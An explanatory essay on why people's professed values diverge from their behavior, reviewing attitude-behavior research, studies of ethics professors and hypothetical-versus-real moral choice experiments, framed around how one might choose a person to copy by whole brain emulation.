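# The gap between professed values and behavior, and what it means for choosing a person to emulate

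## What the gap is and why it matters for emulating a person

People often act against principles they sincerely state, especially when acting on them means giving something up and nobody can check. For example, an accountant named Ruth sincerely believes that an expense claim should list what the traveler actually spent, and she has told trainees so for years. After a conference, she fills in a claim form that requires no receipts for amounts below 50 dollars. She took the bus into town for 3 dollars, but she enters 45 for local travel, roughly the price of a taxi, and nobody will ever find out.

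A *professed value* is a principle or priority that a person states as their own, to others or to themselves. Ruth's was that claims should be truthful. An *enacted value* is the priority a person's choices express when choosing means giving up something of real value. Honesty would have cost Ruth 42 dollars, and on this occasion she put the money first. The *gap* is the difference between what a person professes and what they do in a situation to which the professed value applies. If Ruth had only ever said that people should not steal large sums, her padded claim would not have contradicted it. One form is also weak evidence of an enacted value, because an observer who saw only that form could not tell whether Ruth pads one claim in two hundred or all of them, and those habits reflect different priorities.

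### Five explanations for one false claim

The form looks the same under several quite different accounts of what went on in Ruth's head.

Suppose instead that she never believed claims should be truthful, and teaches the rule because her firm pays her to. Then she is lying about her values, and there is no inner conflict to explain, because she doesn't hold the principle she teaches. She might tell a close friend her real view, or reveal it in an anonymous questionnaire.

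In everyday speech, *moral hypocrisy* also covers that liar. The psychologist Daniel Batson defines it more narrowly in *What's Wrong with Morality?* (2011), as the motivation to appear moral while, if possible, avoiding the cost of being moral. He contrasts it with moral integrity, the motivation to actually be moral. Scientists usually explain moral people's failure to act morally by poor moral judgment or pressure from the situation, and Batson adds moral hypocrisy to these explanations. A person can also want to appear moral to herself. In that case Ruth would be uncomfortable writing down a figure that she recognized as false, so she takes care not to quite recognize it. She tells herself that she could have taken a taxi, which the firm budgets for, and that she skipped lunch. She gets the money and still sees herself as honest. If someone asked her that evening whether she is honest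 about expenses, she would say yes without feeling that she was lying. If she had to enter "the amount printed on your ticket," this Ruth would have less room for such reasoning and might well write 3.

Another Ruth doesn't tell herself any such story. She knows she ought to type 3, but she thinks of her overdrawn account and types 45. Philosophers call this *weakness of will*: acting against one's own sincere judgment of what is best. She will probably regret it, and she might even vote for a rule requiring receipts for everything, to spare herself the next temptation. In *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?*, Batson and Elizabeth Thompson describe something similar called "overpowered integrity", in which people at first intend to be moral but give up that goal once they see what they would lose by it. Unlike the weak-willed person, who still thinks honesty is best while acting dishonestly,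 someone who gives up the goal may have stopped thinking so for that moment.

Ruth may also have *failed to foresee her own behavior*. A month before the trip, a colleague asked what she would do with a form like this one, and she said she would enter the bus fare. She believed this, but she was picturing a calm afternoon at her desk rather than midnight in an airport with the rent due. Her mistake about herself explains why her forecast was wrong, while temptation or a convenient story is still needed to explain why she entered 45. For anyone who has to rely on such forecasts, the wrong forecast is the more serious problem.

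Or she has *changed her mind*. Since her last training session she has worked sixty unpaid hours, and she has concluded that staff may fairly recover from a firm what it owes them. She would now defend this to the trainees. She no longer professes her old value, so an observer who still sees a gap is working from an out-of-date record. But a hypocrite would also come up with a convenient new principle, so it helps to know whether she changed her view before the temptation or after it. It also helps to see how she responds when the principle works against her, for instance when a junior whom she has underpaid pads a claim on her own budget. If she really holds the principle, she will accept it then too.

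Real cases are often mixtures of these, and Ruth may not know herself which account is the true one.

### Whole brain emulation and its present state

This gap is an old topic in psychology and ethics, but it becomes an unusual practical problem once someone proposes to copy a person's mind into software. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe *whole brain emulation* as the attempt to build a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. They distinguish this from simulation, which matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes behind them. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could convincingly imitate the diarist's style and opinions but would most likely invent an answer if asked about a childhood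 memory that the diary omits.

A model trained on Ruth's diary and teaching notes would have learned her professed values. An emulation of Ruth would be software that reproduces the workings of her brain closely enough to behave as she would, so it would also reproduce whatever led her to fill in the form as she did.

To build such an emulation, researchers would record how neurons behave in living brains. After a person's death, they would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometers thick, image the slices, and trace every neuron and its connections from slice to slice. This destroys the brain and produces a wiring diagram, or *connectome*. They would then write equations for the neurons and their connections, tune the equations until the model's activity matched the recordings, and link the model to a simulated or robotic body.

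Nobody has come close to emulating a human brain. In September, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the largest complete brain map by number of neurons for Google Research and its partners. It covers a male fruit fly with about 166,000 neurons. A human brain has some 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many. By the time of the 2025 report, the largest piece of human brain imaged at the necessary resolution was about one cubic millimeter, and researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. A map is not enough either. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but attempts to emulate its brain activity have failed. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, doctoral student Davy Deng points to these failures and concludes that wiring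 alone holds too little information.

Claims to have uploaded an animal need some care, because lifelike movement is weak evidence that the brain model behind it is right. In March 2026 Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and its video showed a virtual fly walking and grooming. The Carboncopies Foundation objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the body model already contained those movements as ready-made routines, which the brain model merely switched on. Two weeks after the announcement, other researchers drove a virtual fly's body with a network based on a worm's connectome, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

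In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, optimistically estimates that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, provided that researchers first succeed with brains of under a million neurons. He puts the margin of error at 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives an estimate of "a few decades". Schons doubts that AI will shorten the timeline as much as recent AI progress might suggest, because so much of the work involves physically handling tissue. AI much stronger than today's could still overturn the estimate by taking over tracing, modeling and experiment design, but preparing and imaging a whole human brain would still take months.

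Schons expects researchers to build the first human emulation by pooling data from many brains, which would give a generic model without any one person's memories and character. Projects that start from living individuals use much coarser data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that Stanford University's planned "digital twin" of the human brain is an AI model to be trained on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Imaging of that kind cannot resolve single neurons. According to a 2026 review by Ruohan Zhang and colleagues, summarized in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, the fidelity of any such twin depends on how much of the individual's brain researchers can measure and keep measuring as it changes. Copying Ruth, including her habits about expense forms, is therefore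 harder than building the generic emulation forecast for the late 2040s.

### What an interview could establish

A copied person's values would matter because of what the copy might be able to do. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an uploaded human as disconnected from humanity and very powerful, through fast and self-modified thinking. But it also grants that an emulation would be "aligned or mostly-aligned" in a sense, meaning that it would largely want what humans want. Some people have proposed copying a carefully chosen person for this reason, and anyone drawn to the idea has to decide whom to copy.

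A *candidate* is a person being considered for emulation. The scan destroys the brain, so interviewers have to question the candidate beforehand, but they can take as long as they like. They could spend months with Ruth, which raises the question of what they would know at the end.

The interviewers would certainly know what the candidate professes, but an interview differs from the situations that count in nearly every respect that seems relevant. She knows that others are watching, she can give a principled answer without sacrificing anything, and the interviewers' decision depends on what she tells them. The emulation might act where nobody could check it and where it could gain a great deal by violating the values she professed.

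The five explanations also differ in how easily interviews can detect them. A liar may slip, and interviewers who talk to her friends and read her old expense claims have some chance of catching her. A hypocrite in Batson's sense may not be consciously lying, because she believes the flattering answer. A weak-willed candidate may describe her lapses frankly if someone asks about her past conduct as well as her principles. Someone who has never held much power can only guess how she would use it, and she may be confident but wrong. An accurate answer will also stop being true if the candidate later changes her mind, which is a real worry with software that could run for a very long time. Better scanning would solve none of these problems, since a more exact copy of Ruth would just pad her expense claim more reliably.

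Another question is whether the copy should act on the values Ruth enacts now or those she would hold after long reflection. The second option resembles "coherent extrapolated volition", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to aim an AI at what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Either way, somebody must first find out what the candidate is like.

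### The statistics behind the evidence

Deciding how much to trust a candidate's answers is partly a measurement problem, and readers need only a few statistical ideas to follow the research.

An *effect size* expresses how far apart two groups are. Imagine that a firm picks half its staff at random and warns them that auditors will check their claims. The warned staff overclaim by 20 dollars on average, the others by 26. Whether 6 dollars is a lot depends on how much people differ anyway, and the standard deviation measures that: it is, roughly, the typical distance between one person and the group's average. If it is 12 dollars, the effect size is

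d = (26 − 20) / 12 = 0.5.

Some papers report g, which is d with a correction for small samples. By a loose convention, psychologists call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even at 0.5 the groups overlap heavily. If overclaiming follows a bell curve in each group and one person is drawn at random from each, the unwarned person will have overclaimed more in only about 64 of 100 draws. An average effect therefore gives limited guidance about the single person an emulation copies.

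A *correlation*, r, is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures vary together. At 0, one measure doesn't help predict the other, at least along a straight line. At 1, the two measures plotted against each other fall exactly on a rising line. The *predictive validity* of a test or interview is the correlation between people's scores on it and the later behavior it is meant to predict. If an honesty interview has a validity of 0.3, then, again assuming bell curves, about 60 percent of the people who score in the top half will also be in the more honest half, compared with 50 percent by chance. At a validity of 0.5, the figure is 67 percent.

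A high correlation between predictions and behavior doesn't mean the gap between them is small. If every employee overclaimed by exactly 40 dollars more than they had predicted, the correlation would be perfect, and every employee would still have a gap. A high correlation means that the interview ranks people well, but it doesn't show whether the best of them is good enough to emulate.

Single studies are noisy, so researchers combine them in a *meta-analysis*, which averages their results and gives more weight to the more precise studies, usually the larger ones. Journals have long preferred "significant" results, meaning results that would occur less than 5 percent of the time if there were no effect, and many studies without one go unpublished. This *publication bias* can greatly inflate the average. Suppose the true effect is a tiny d of 0.1 and each study compares two groups of 30.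 A study of that size reaches significance only if its observed d exceeds about 0.5. If journals publish only the studies that reach significance in the expected direction, every published effect is at least five times the true one, and averaging a hundred of them will not fix this. Analysts can look for signs of publication bias, such as small studies with suspiciously large effects, and try to correct for it, but different corrections can give quite different results.

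A *preregistered replication* deals with this more directly. Researchers repeat an earlier experiment on new people, but first they publicly deposit their hypothesis, sample size and planned analysis, so readers can tell if they later switch to an analysis with a more pleasing result. Some journals agree to publish the study before the results are in, which removes the incentive to hide a dull result. Where a large preregistered replication disagrees with an average of small older studies, the replication usually deserves more weight. But a procedure that tempted students in one country and decade may not tempt people in another, so a failure to find the effect may reflect the new setting more than any error in the original.

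## How well stated attitudes predict what people do

Psychologists have been measuring the gap between professed values and behavior for about a century, mostly by asking people about their *attitude* toward something, meaning whether they view it favorably or unfavorably, and then observing how they act. Not every attitude is a professed value, since a person can dislike a brand of soap without it being a matter of principle. This section starts with attitude studies because there are many hundreds of them and few studies of moral principles.

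### A couple at the hotel desk

In 1931 the Stanford sociologist Richard LaPiere took two Chinese students on a tour of the United States, which Jonathan Fetter-Vorm retells in *Attitudes vs Actions*. Prejudice against Asians was strong, and LaPiere expected hotels and restaurants to turn the couple away. Only one of the 251 they visited did. Six months later he wrote to all of them to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that answered, 118 (92 percent) said no.

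The hotels and restaurants in LaPiere's study treated guests better than their letters indicated. We usually imagine the opposite, that people profess noble values and then fall short of them.

LaPiere's 1934 study is weak evidence about individuals, although it became famous as proof that attitudes don't predict behavior. The person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple, so nobody can compare one person's words with the same person's actions. About half the establishments never replied. The owners were asked about a whole category of people, while the clerks dealt with two particular guests traveling with a white professor. And because only one establishment refused the couple, behavior varied too little to show whether the letters predicted it, even if they had ranked the owners perfectly by prejudice.

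LaPiere's own aim was different, according to *Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989). He wanted to warn against assuming that a questionnaire measures a true attitude, which he took to be a tendency to act in a certain way. In that reading, the clerks' attitude was tolerant enough and the letter measured it poorly. Whichever reading is right, anyone who relied on the letters would have planned the trip badly. Nobody can rerun the study to settle the matter, because an American hotel that gave such an answer in writing today would be admitting to breaking the law.

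### Children who called cheating wrong

A few years before LaPiere's tour, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May properly compared words with deeds by testing the same children on both. They were studying how to measure character at Teachers College in New York. They gave schoolchildren paper tests about right and wrong, along with ordinary-looking school tests that made cheating easy. In some, children could use the answer sheet while working or while grading their own papers. In others, which were speed tests, children could add answers when they should have been correcting the ones they had.

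In *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1927), Hartshorne and May compared 358 children's conduct with their answers to a question about John, a boy who cheated on a test to help his class win a contest for high grades. Of the 299 children who called John's cheating wrong, 216 had cheated at least once themselves. That is 72 percent, the same rate as among all 358. Thirteen of the 14 children who called it right had also cheated, but that group is too small to tell us much.

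Scores on whole tests predicted little more. For cheating on the speed tests, the correlations with moral knowledge ran from +0.03 to −0.18, where a negative number means that children who knew more cheated less. For the answer-sheet tests, most were between −0.15 and −0.26. Hartshorne and May then tried to build a better test from only the questions that had separated 25 very dishonest children from 25 honest ones. The new test separated those two groups very well, but the dishonest children came from an institution for children from broken homes and the honest ones from a private school, so the questions may mostly have reflected the difference between the two places. When Hartshorne and May tried the questions on new groups of honest and dishonest children from the same suburban schools, the difference no longer met their threshold for ruling out chance.

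Scores on a test that asked children what to do in tricky situations had a correlation with answer-sheet cheating of −0.18 across individual children, but −0.80 across the averages of 16 classrooms. Hartshorne and May suspected that a teacher, a school or a class tradition could improve both the children's answers and their conduct, without the answers guiding any one child's conduct. The −0.80 is a rough estimate because there were so few classrooms, but it is still a reason to be careful with a candidate from a community that professes good values and behaves well. She may share the community's professed values without behaving as well.

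The written tests also measured something less than a professed value. A child can mark cheating as wrong, just as she marks 7 times 8 as 56, because adults want that answer.

In their larger work, published between 1928 and 1930, Hartshorne and May found that children who cheated in one setting were often honest in another. The correlation between one honesty test and another averaged only about 0.23, so if we rank children by one test, about 57 percent of the top half will also be in the top half on the next. Since a child's conduct in one situation hardly predicted her conduct in another, it would have been surprising if her opinions had predicted it much better.

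### From Wicker's pessimism to the large averages

Allan Wicker's *Attitudes versus Actions* (1969) reviewed 42 studies, on subjects from ethnic relations and jobs to breastfeeding. A Kendall Hunt textbook reports that most of the correlations were quite low, some of them close to zero, though others reached 0.60. MeasuringU's *Do Attitudes Predict Behavior?* reports that they rarely exceeded 0.30 and quotes Wicker's conclusion that attitudes were considerably more likely to be unrelated or only slightly related to actions than closely related to them.

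Later reviewers had more studies and better methods, and they reached more positive conclusions. Kraus combined 88 studies in *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior* (1995) and concluded that attitudes "significantly and substantially predict future behavior." *The behavior in attitude-behavior consistency* (Wallace, 1993) found an average correlation of 0.42 in 240 studies. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (Wallace and three colleagues, 2005) reviewed 797 studies and found an average of 0.41.

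This recovery is smaller than it may seem. At a correlation of 0.41, about 63 percent of the people in the top half on attitude will also be in the top half on behavior, compared with 60 percent at 0.30. The pessimists and the optimists disagreed partly about whether to call that a lot. I think the review *Attitudes and behavior* is right that the links are large enough to show that important causes are at work, but too small for attitude answers to serve as "mechanical substitutes for behavioral measures."

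The average correlations probably overstate how well an interviewer can predict moral behavior from stated attitudes. Kraus found higher correlations in studies where people reported their own behavior, and someone who wants to look consistent can adjust the report to fit the attitude. In Wallace's dissertation, attitudes were better at predicting whether people would approach or avoid something than whether they would help or harm someone, and professed moral values are largely about helping and harming. In the 2005 analysis, the correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.30 when people felt social pressure one standard deviation above the mean and the behavior was one standard deviation harder than average. That drop is modest, but a powerful emulation might face much more strain.

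Some attitudes predict behavior much better than others. Glasman and Albarracín's *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (2006) covers only newly formed attitudes toward unfamiliar things, such as new puzzles, invented products or a proposed exam requirement. This rules out old habits, which can produce both an attitude and a behavior and so make one seem to cause the other. It also excludes studies that recorded only what people intended to do, which left 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants. Attitudes predicted behavior better when they were stable and came to mind easily. Direct experience with the thing and frequent statement of the attitude both helped by making the attitude easier to recall. Confidence in the attitude and information relevant to the behavior also helped.

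Most candidates lack direct experience of great power when they say how they would use it. In the same research, people who had heard or thought about only one side of an issue acted on their attitudes more reliably than people who had considered both. If that carries over from puzzles and products to moral principles, which is far from certain, the thoughtful candidate whom interviewers would probably prefer may also be harder to predict.

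### Asking about the same thing

Much of the early disappointment came from comparing people's answers to broad questions with specific acts. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) proposed describing both the attitude and the act by four elements: action, target, context and time. Under their *correspondence principle*, an attitude can be expected to predict an act only if the two match on these elements. They reviewed the existing research and found strong relations only where at least the target and the action matched.

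"Honesty is important" specifies no action, target, context or time. Ruth, the accountant who claimed 45 dollars for a 3-dollar bus ride, performed an act that had all four, since she entered an amount, on an expense form, alone and without receipts, after a particular conference. A matching question would be something like "When you fill in the travel form after next month's conference, will you enter what you actually paid?" LaPiere's letter was also a poor match for the behavior, because its target was a whole ethnic group, while the clerks were dealing with one couple.

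The principle explains a good deal and is easy to apply. But as the question gets narrower, Ruth's answer becomes less a statement of her values and more a forecast of what she will do on one evening. Interviewers would also need a new question for every situation. An employer can list most of the situations an accountant will meet, but nobody can do that for an emulation that might run for decades, so its interviewers would have to rely on broad questions for much of what they wanted to know.

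If the attitude question has to stay broad, researchers can match it by measuring behavior across many acts.

### Many acts instead of one

This second repair is the *aggregation principle*, which the psychologist Seymour Epstein championed in 1979. A single act depends partly on the person and partly on accidents of the day, such as a headache or impatient people in a queue. Over many acts, the accidents tend to cancel out. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate* compares this to students measuring a long distance with meter sticks. They sometimes lay the sticks too close together and sometimes too far apart, but these mistakes largely even out.

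The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the gain. Suppose that any two honesty tests correlate at r, and that we add up a child's results on k of them. The correlation between this total and her total on another k tests of the same kind is

r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

The formula follows from counting pairs of tests. If every test is scaled so that its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 1, each of the k tests in the first set has a covariance of r with each of the k tests in the second. There are k² such pairs, so the two totals have a covariance of k²r. The variance of either total is k, from the variances of its tests, plus k(k − 1)r, from the covariances between them. Dividing the covariance of the totals by this variance gives their correlation, and canceling a k gives the formula.

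With Hartshorne and May's r of 0.23 and nine tests,

r_9 = (9 × 0.23) / (1 + 8 × 0.23) = 2.07 / 2.84 ≈ 0.73.

The same data that made honesty seem to depend mostly on the situation also contain a fairly stable difference between children. If we rank the children by honesty on nine tests, about 76 percent of the top half will be in the top half on the next nine, compared with 57 percent when we use one test to predict one other.

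But 0.73 is the correlation between two totals. If we use the nine tests to predict a single tenth test, the same kind of counting gives a correlation of 9r / √(9 + 72r), or about 0.41. Adding more tests hardly helps. Even with infinitely many, the correlation cannot rise above the square root of 0.23, or about 0.48, because the chance influences on that single test don't average out. A long record of a candidate's conduct could therefore be quite useful for predicting how honest her emulation would be on average over thousands of decisions. It would be much less useful for predicting one irreversible decision, and a powerful emulation might need only one to do enormous damage.

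The formula also assumes that future tests are of the same kind as past ones. What a child did with nine chances to cheat at arithmetic is good evidence of what she will do with a tenth, but it may be poor evidence of what she would do with a chance to take over a government. The nine results also have to be acts, because asking her nine times whether she is honest would reliably measure what she says but not necessarily what she does.

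### Whether people have characters at all

Around the turn of the century, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used results like these against the traditional idea of character. They targeted the *global trait*, a disposition such as honesty or compassion that a person shows reliably over time and across very different situations. Christian Miller's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) sets out their argument that if most people had the traditional virtues or vices, well-designed experiments would show them behaving accordingly. Experiments show instead, they argue, that trivial features of a situation change what people do, so most people don't have such virtues or vices.

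Harman and Doris relied mostly on experiments about helping. In one, participants heard a crash in the next room and a woman crying out in pain. Of those who were alone, 70 percent tried to help her, compared with 7 percent of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. In another, 88 percent of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped to pick up dropped papers, compared with 4 percent of those who had not. In one version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 65 percent of participants followed orders to give what they believed were electric shocks up to the highest level, although they could hear the victim screaming. Harman and Doris argued that a compassionate person would not need a dime to help with some papers, and would not ignore a cry of pain because a stranger did.

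Later research has raised doubts about some of this evidence. The dime study had replication problems, although in other studies people in a good mood also helped more. The bystander result may be partly due to the laboratory setting. When researchers analyzed 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom, at least one bystander intervened in 91 percent of cases. This doesn't refute the laboratory result, because on average 16 people were present and fewer than four intervened.

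Such experiments are also limited even when they replicate. Each participant in the crash study faced only one version of it, so the results can show that most people are less compassionate than we would like, but not whether the people who helped would also have helped elsewhere. To find that out, researchers have to watch the same people in several situations. Hartshorne and May did this and found correlations between tests that were low but above zero.

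The psychologist William Fleeson argues in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) that both sides of that debate are partly right. Traits poorly predict what someone does at a given moment, as situationists claim, and a typical person's behavior varies a lot. But someone's average behavior over long stretches is highly stable, as trait theorists claim. Fleeson has people carry a small device for a few weeks and rate their current behavior several times a day, for instance how extraverted or conscientious it is. He treats a person's trait as the whole distribution of that behavior instead of a single score. The method still relies on people describing themselves, and a few ordinary weeks contain few serious temptations.

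Miller himself thinks that most people have *mixed traits*, which carry over from one situation to another but are neither good enough to count as virtues nor bad enough to count as vices. These traits combine conflicting dispositions. Someone may be disposed both to help people in need and to avoid embarrassment, so she helps when alone but freezes beside an unconcerned stranger. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver interpret the bystander results similarly, and they add that people don't realize how strongly the fear of embarrassment affects them. If so, a candidate may not mention in her interview the disposition that determines what she does.

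The psychologist Walter Mischel, whom many regard as the leader of situationism, came to look for stable patterns of the form "if this happens, she does that." At a summer camp for children, he and his colleagues found that one child would respond to teasing with verbal aggression while another would not. A child's behavior changed from one situation to the next, but the pattern of changes was characteristic of that child. An emulation would copy a person's whole pattern, including the parts interviewers don't know because they never saw the person in the relevant situations.

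Many defenders of virtue ethics reply that virtue is rare, as Plato and Aristotle thought. Doris himself allowed that the experiments leave room for a few virtuous people. This can look like a retreat for ethical theory, but someone choosing a person to emulate needs only one virtuous person. The hard part is recognizing that person, and what people say about morality may be a poor guide to who is virtuous.

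### Ethics professors

Professional ethicists offer a way to test whether careful thought about morality makes people act on their principles. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, 2014) compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields, all at universities in five US states. Schwitzgebel and Rust asked each professor to rate various acts as morally good or bad and then to report their own conduct, which they could check directly for some questions. The ethicists did not behave significantly better than both comparison groups on any issue.

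*The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, an earlier manuscript (2011), gives the details, and the pattern is clearest for meat. Sixty percent of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 percent of other philosophers and 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. Asked about their last evening meal, 37 percent of ethicists said it had included such meat, compared with 33 percent of other philosophers and 45 percent of professors outside philosophy. Ethicists were more likely to report eating none at all. In every group, those who condemned meat ate less of it, but a very large difference between the groups in what they professed went with a small difference in what they had for dinner.

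To check what professors said about their conduct, Schwitzgebel and Rust sent them up to three emails that appeared to come from students. More than 80 percent in each group had said that it is bad not to answer student emails consistently. Those who said so answered 63 percent of the test emails, and those who didn't answered 61 percent. Of the 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and received all three, only 31 percent answered them all. Some explained afterwards that they had been thinking of students whose names they recognized, which is a fair excuse in some cases. The professors' moral ratings correlated at 0.26 with the reply rates they claimed, but showed no detectable relation to whether they answered the test emails. A researcher who had only the questionnaire would have concluded that professors' principles modestly guided their email habits.

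The charity questions illustrate Ajzen and Fishbein's principle. The professors' ratings of how good it is to donate 10 percent of one's income did not correlate with what they said they had given. But the percentage they said a typical professor should give did correlate with the percentage they reported giving, at 0.62 for professors outside philosophy, 0.46 for philosophers who weren't ethicists, and 0.33 for ethicists. They gave both percentages in the same questionnaire, so some of the correlation may come from people trying to give consistent answers.

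Ethicists' behavior matched their attitudes most closely on voting, for which Schwitzgebel and Rust had official records. The correlation between how good they rated voting and how often they voted was 0.36, compared with practically zero for professors outside philosophy. Pooled over all the issues, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.24, with no reliable difference between the groups. These are well below the 0.41 in the large meta-analysis, which covered attitudes of every kind.

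A comparison of groups can't rule out the possibility that ethicists started out worse than other people and improved. But that matters little to someone choosing whom to emulate, who needs to know how ethicists behave now. These data give no reason to expect better conduct from an ethicist than from a chemist.

The result has held up fairly well elsewhere. In 2019 Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner published a preregistered replication with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical* quotes their conclusion that ethicists "did not differ in their moral behavior or attitude-behavior consistency." The exception was meat, which ethicists condemned more than their colleagues did and reported eating less. On some other issues, unlike in the American study, ethicists' views were more lenient than their colleagues'. *The moral behavior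 of ethics professors* (Hou, Ding and Yu, 2024) repeated the survey in mainland China and again found no significant difference between ethicists and other professors on most issues. Only 368 of the 4,482 professors contacted responded, about 8 percent, so the results may reflect professors who like answering questions about morality more than professors in general.

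## Imagined choices compared with real ones

To follow Ajzen and Fishbein's correspondence principle, interviewers can describe a specific situation and ask people what they would do. Researchers can then put people in that situation and see whether the predictions were right. They often aren't, although people don't always predict that they would behave better than they do.

One reason is that a description leaves out details that people have to fill in, as Ruth did when she pictured a calm afternoon instead of an airport at midnight. Imagined choices also tend to lack money that people can keep, a victim they can see, and a deadline.

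People find it especially hard to predict their feelings when they imagine a choice. *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, by Colman, Gold and Pulford, discusses the economist George Loewenstein's *hot-cold empathy gap*, the failure of people in a calm state to appreciate how intense feelings will change what they want and do. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2012) found in three experiments, reported in *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions*, that people overestimated their own willingness to give embarrassing public performances.

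### Paying to spare someone pain

The largest difference between imagined and real moral choices comes from a small experiment in Cambridge, England. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each of 20 volunteers a real £20 note. Each volunteer had met a second participant, who was secretly working with the experimenters, and had felt a mild sample shock. In each of 20 rounds, the volunteer could pay up to £1 to weaken a painful shock to the other person, and paying the full £1 canceled it. After each choice, the volunteer watched a recorded video of the other person's hand reacting, believing it was live. At the end, a random draw multiplied the money each volunteer had left by up to ten, so they could take home as much as £200.

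Another 26 people read a short description of this situation and said whether they would spend the money to protect the other person. On average they expected to keep £1.53, while the volunteers with real money kept £12.52, a difference of about two standard deviations. Only 7 percent of those who imagined the choice said they would keep anything, while all 20 who faced it did.

The contrast between 7 and 100 percent exaggerates the gap. The real volunteers made 20 decisions and counted as keeping money if they held back even a few pence in one round, whereas the readers answered a single question about the whole sum. The experimenters also recruited the real group for a study of "economic decisions," which may have put them in a more businesslike frame of mind. Disbelief in the shocks is a less likely explanation, because FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who expressed serious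 doubts, and the 15 firmest believers among the rest still kept £11.75. As in the bystander experiment, each person took part in only one version, so the results can't show whether the people who gave the kindest answers would have behaved best.

In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues made the imagined version more realistic in three steps. One group read a longer description. Another worked through all 20 rounds on a computer, knowing that the money and the shocks were imaginary. A third also met the other participant and felt the sample shock, leaving out only the money, the shocks and the video. People kept more at each step, and the third group kept almost exactly as much as the volunteers with real money. With only 15 people in one group and 20 in the other, the comparison could have missed a true difference of two or three pounds.

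This second result is hard to reconcile with FeldmanHall and colleagues' explanation of the first, that real money had overridden people's aversion to doing harm. The third group had no real money at stake and behaved the same way. The short description may have misled people mostly because it presented 20 small temptations as one large one. Someone who would never agree to let a stranger suffer for £20 may still keep 60 pence in each of several rounds.

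### One mouse or five

Psychologists often study moral choices with *trolley problems*, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Researchers can't stage that for real, so Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) used mice in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. They first asked students at Ghent University to judge ten imaginary dilemmas of this kind. One to two weeks later, each student came into a laboratory and saw two cages connected to a shock machine, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The experimenter explained that when a 20-second timer ran out, the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered any shocks.

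Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 84 percent pressed the button, while 66 percent of the 83 others who only read about them said they would. In this study, facing the real choice made people more willing to harm one animal to spare five.

Students' answers to the ten dilemmas about sacrificing one for many predicted what the readers said they would do about the mice. Among the other students, who faced the real choice, those who had found such sacrifices more acceptable were not reliably more likely to press the button, though they pressed it faster and felt less doubt and discomfort. Questionnaires on empathy, psychopathic traits and the importance of being moral didn't predict the choice either.

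The data are too imprecise to show that moral dilemmas reveal nothing about behavior, though many people drew that conclusion. The link between the dilemmas and the real choice had an odds ratio of 1.35, where 1 means no link. The published figures imply a 95 percent range from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes the 2.14 found among the readers. In a commentary, Evans and Brandt found no significant difference between the two links. Bostyn and Roets accepted this point in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), but noted that the study had too few participants for the test to show much. There was also little variation to predict, because 84 percent of the students made the same choice, just as all but one of the hotels accepted LaPiere's couple.

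Colman and colleagues also doubted that the students had believed in the shocks. When asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would come, the students gave an average of 55 percent. Hindsight may have raised that number, since they had just watched the timer run out without a shock. The results were also similar when Bostyn and his colleagues took skepticism into account. Still, a student who half suspected that no shock would come wasn't facing quite the dilemma that the experimenters intended.

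### Orphans' meals and human volunteers

An earlier experiment avoided deception and found the opposite shift. Gold, Colman and Pulford (2014), in *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems*, set aside money for meals at a Ugandan orphanage. Participants at the University of Leicester read about the children and then watched a ball on a screen roll toward photographs of five of them, who would each lose a meal if it hit. They had 11 seconds to divert it toward a single child, who would lose a meal instead. The experimenters actually deducted the lost meals from their donation.

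Eighty percent of the British participants diverted the ball, compared with 91 percent of a separate British group who imagined the task. Among Chinese participants, the figures were 49 and 73 percent. The British difference could be chance in groups of 45 and 55 people, but the Chinese one probably isn't. The Chinese difference could partly reflect the procedure, because anyone who hesitated for 11 seconds counted as refusing. The Chinese participants who imagined the task had no time limit and read about it in their own language.

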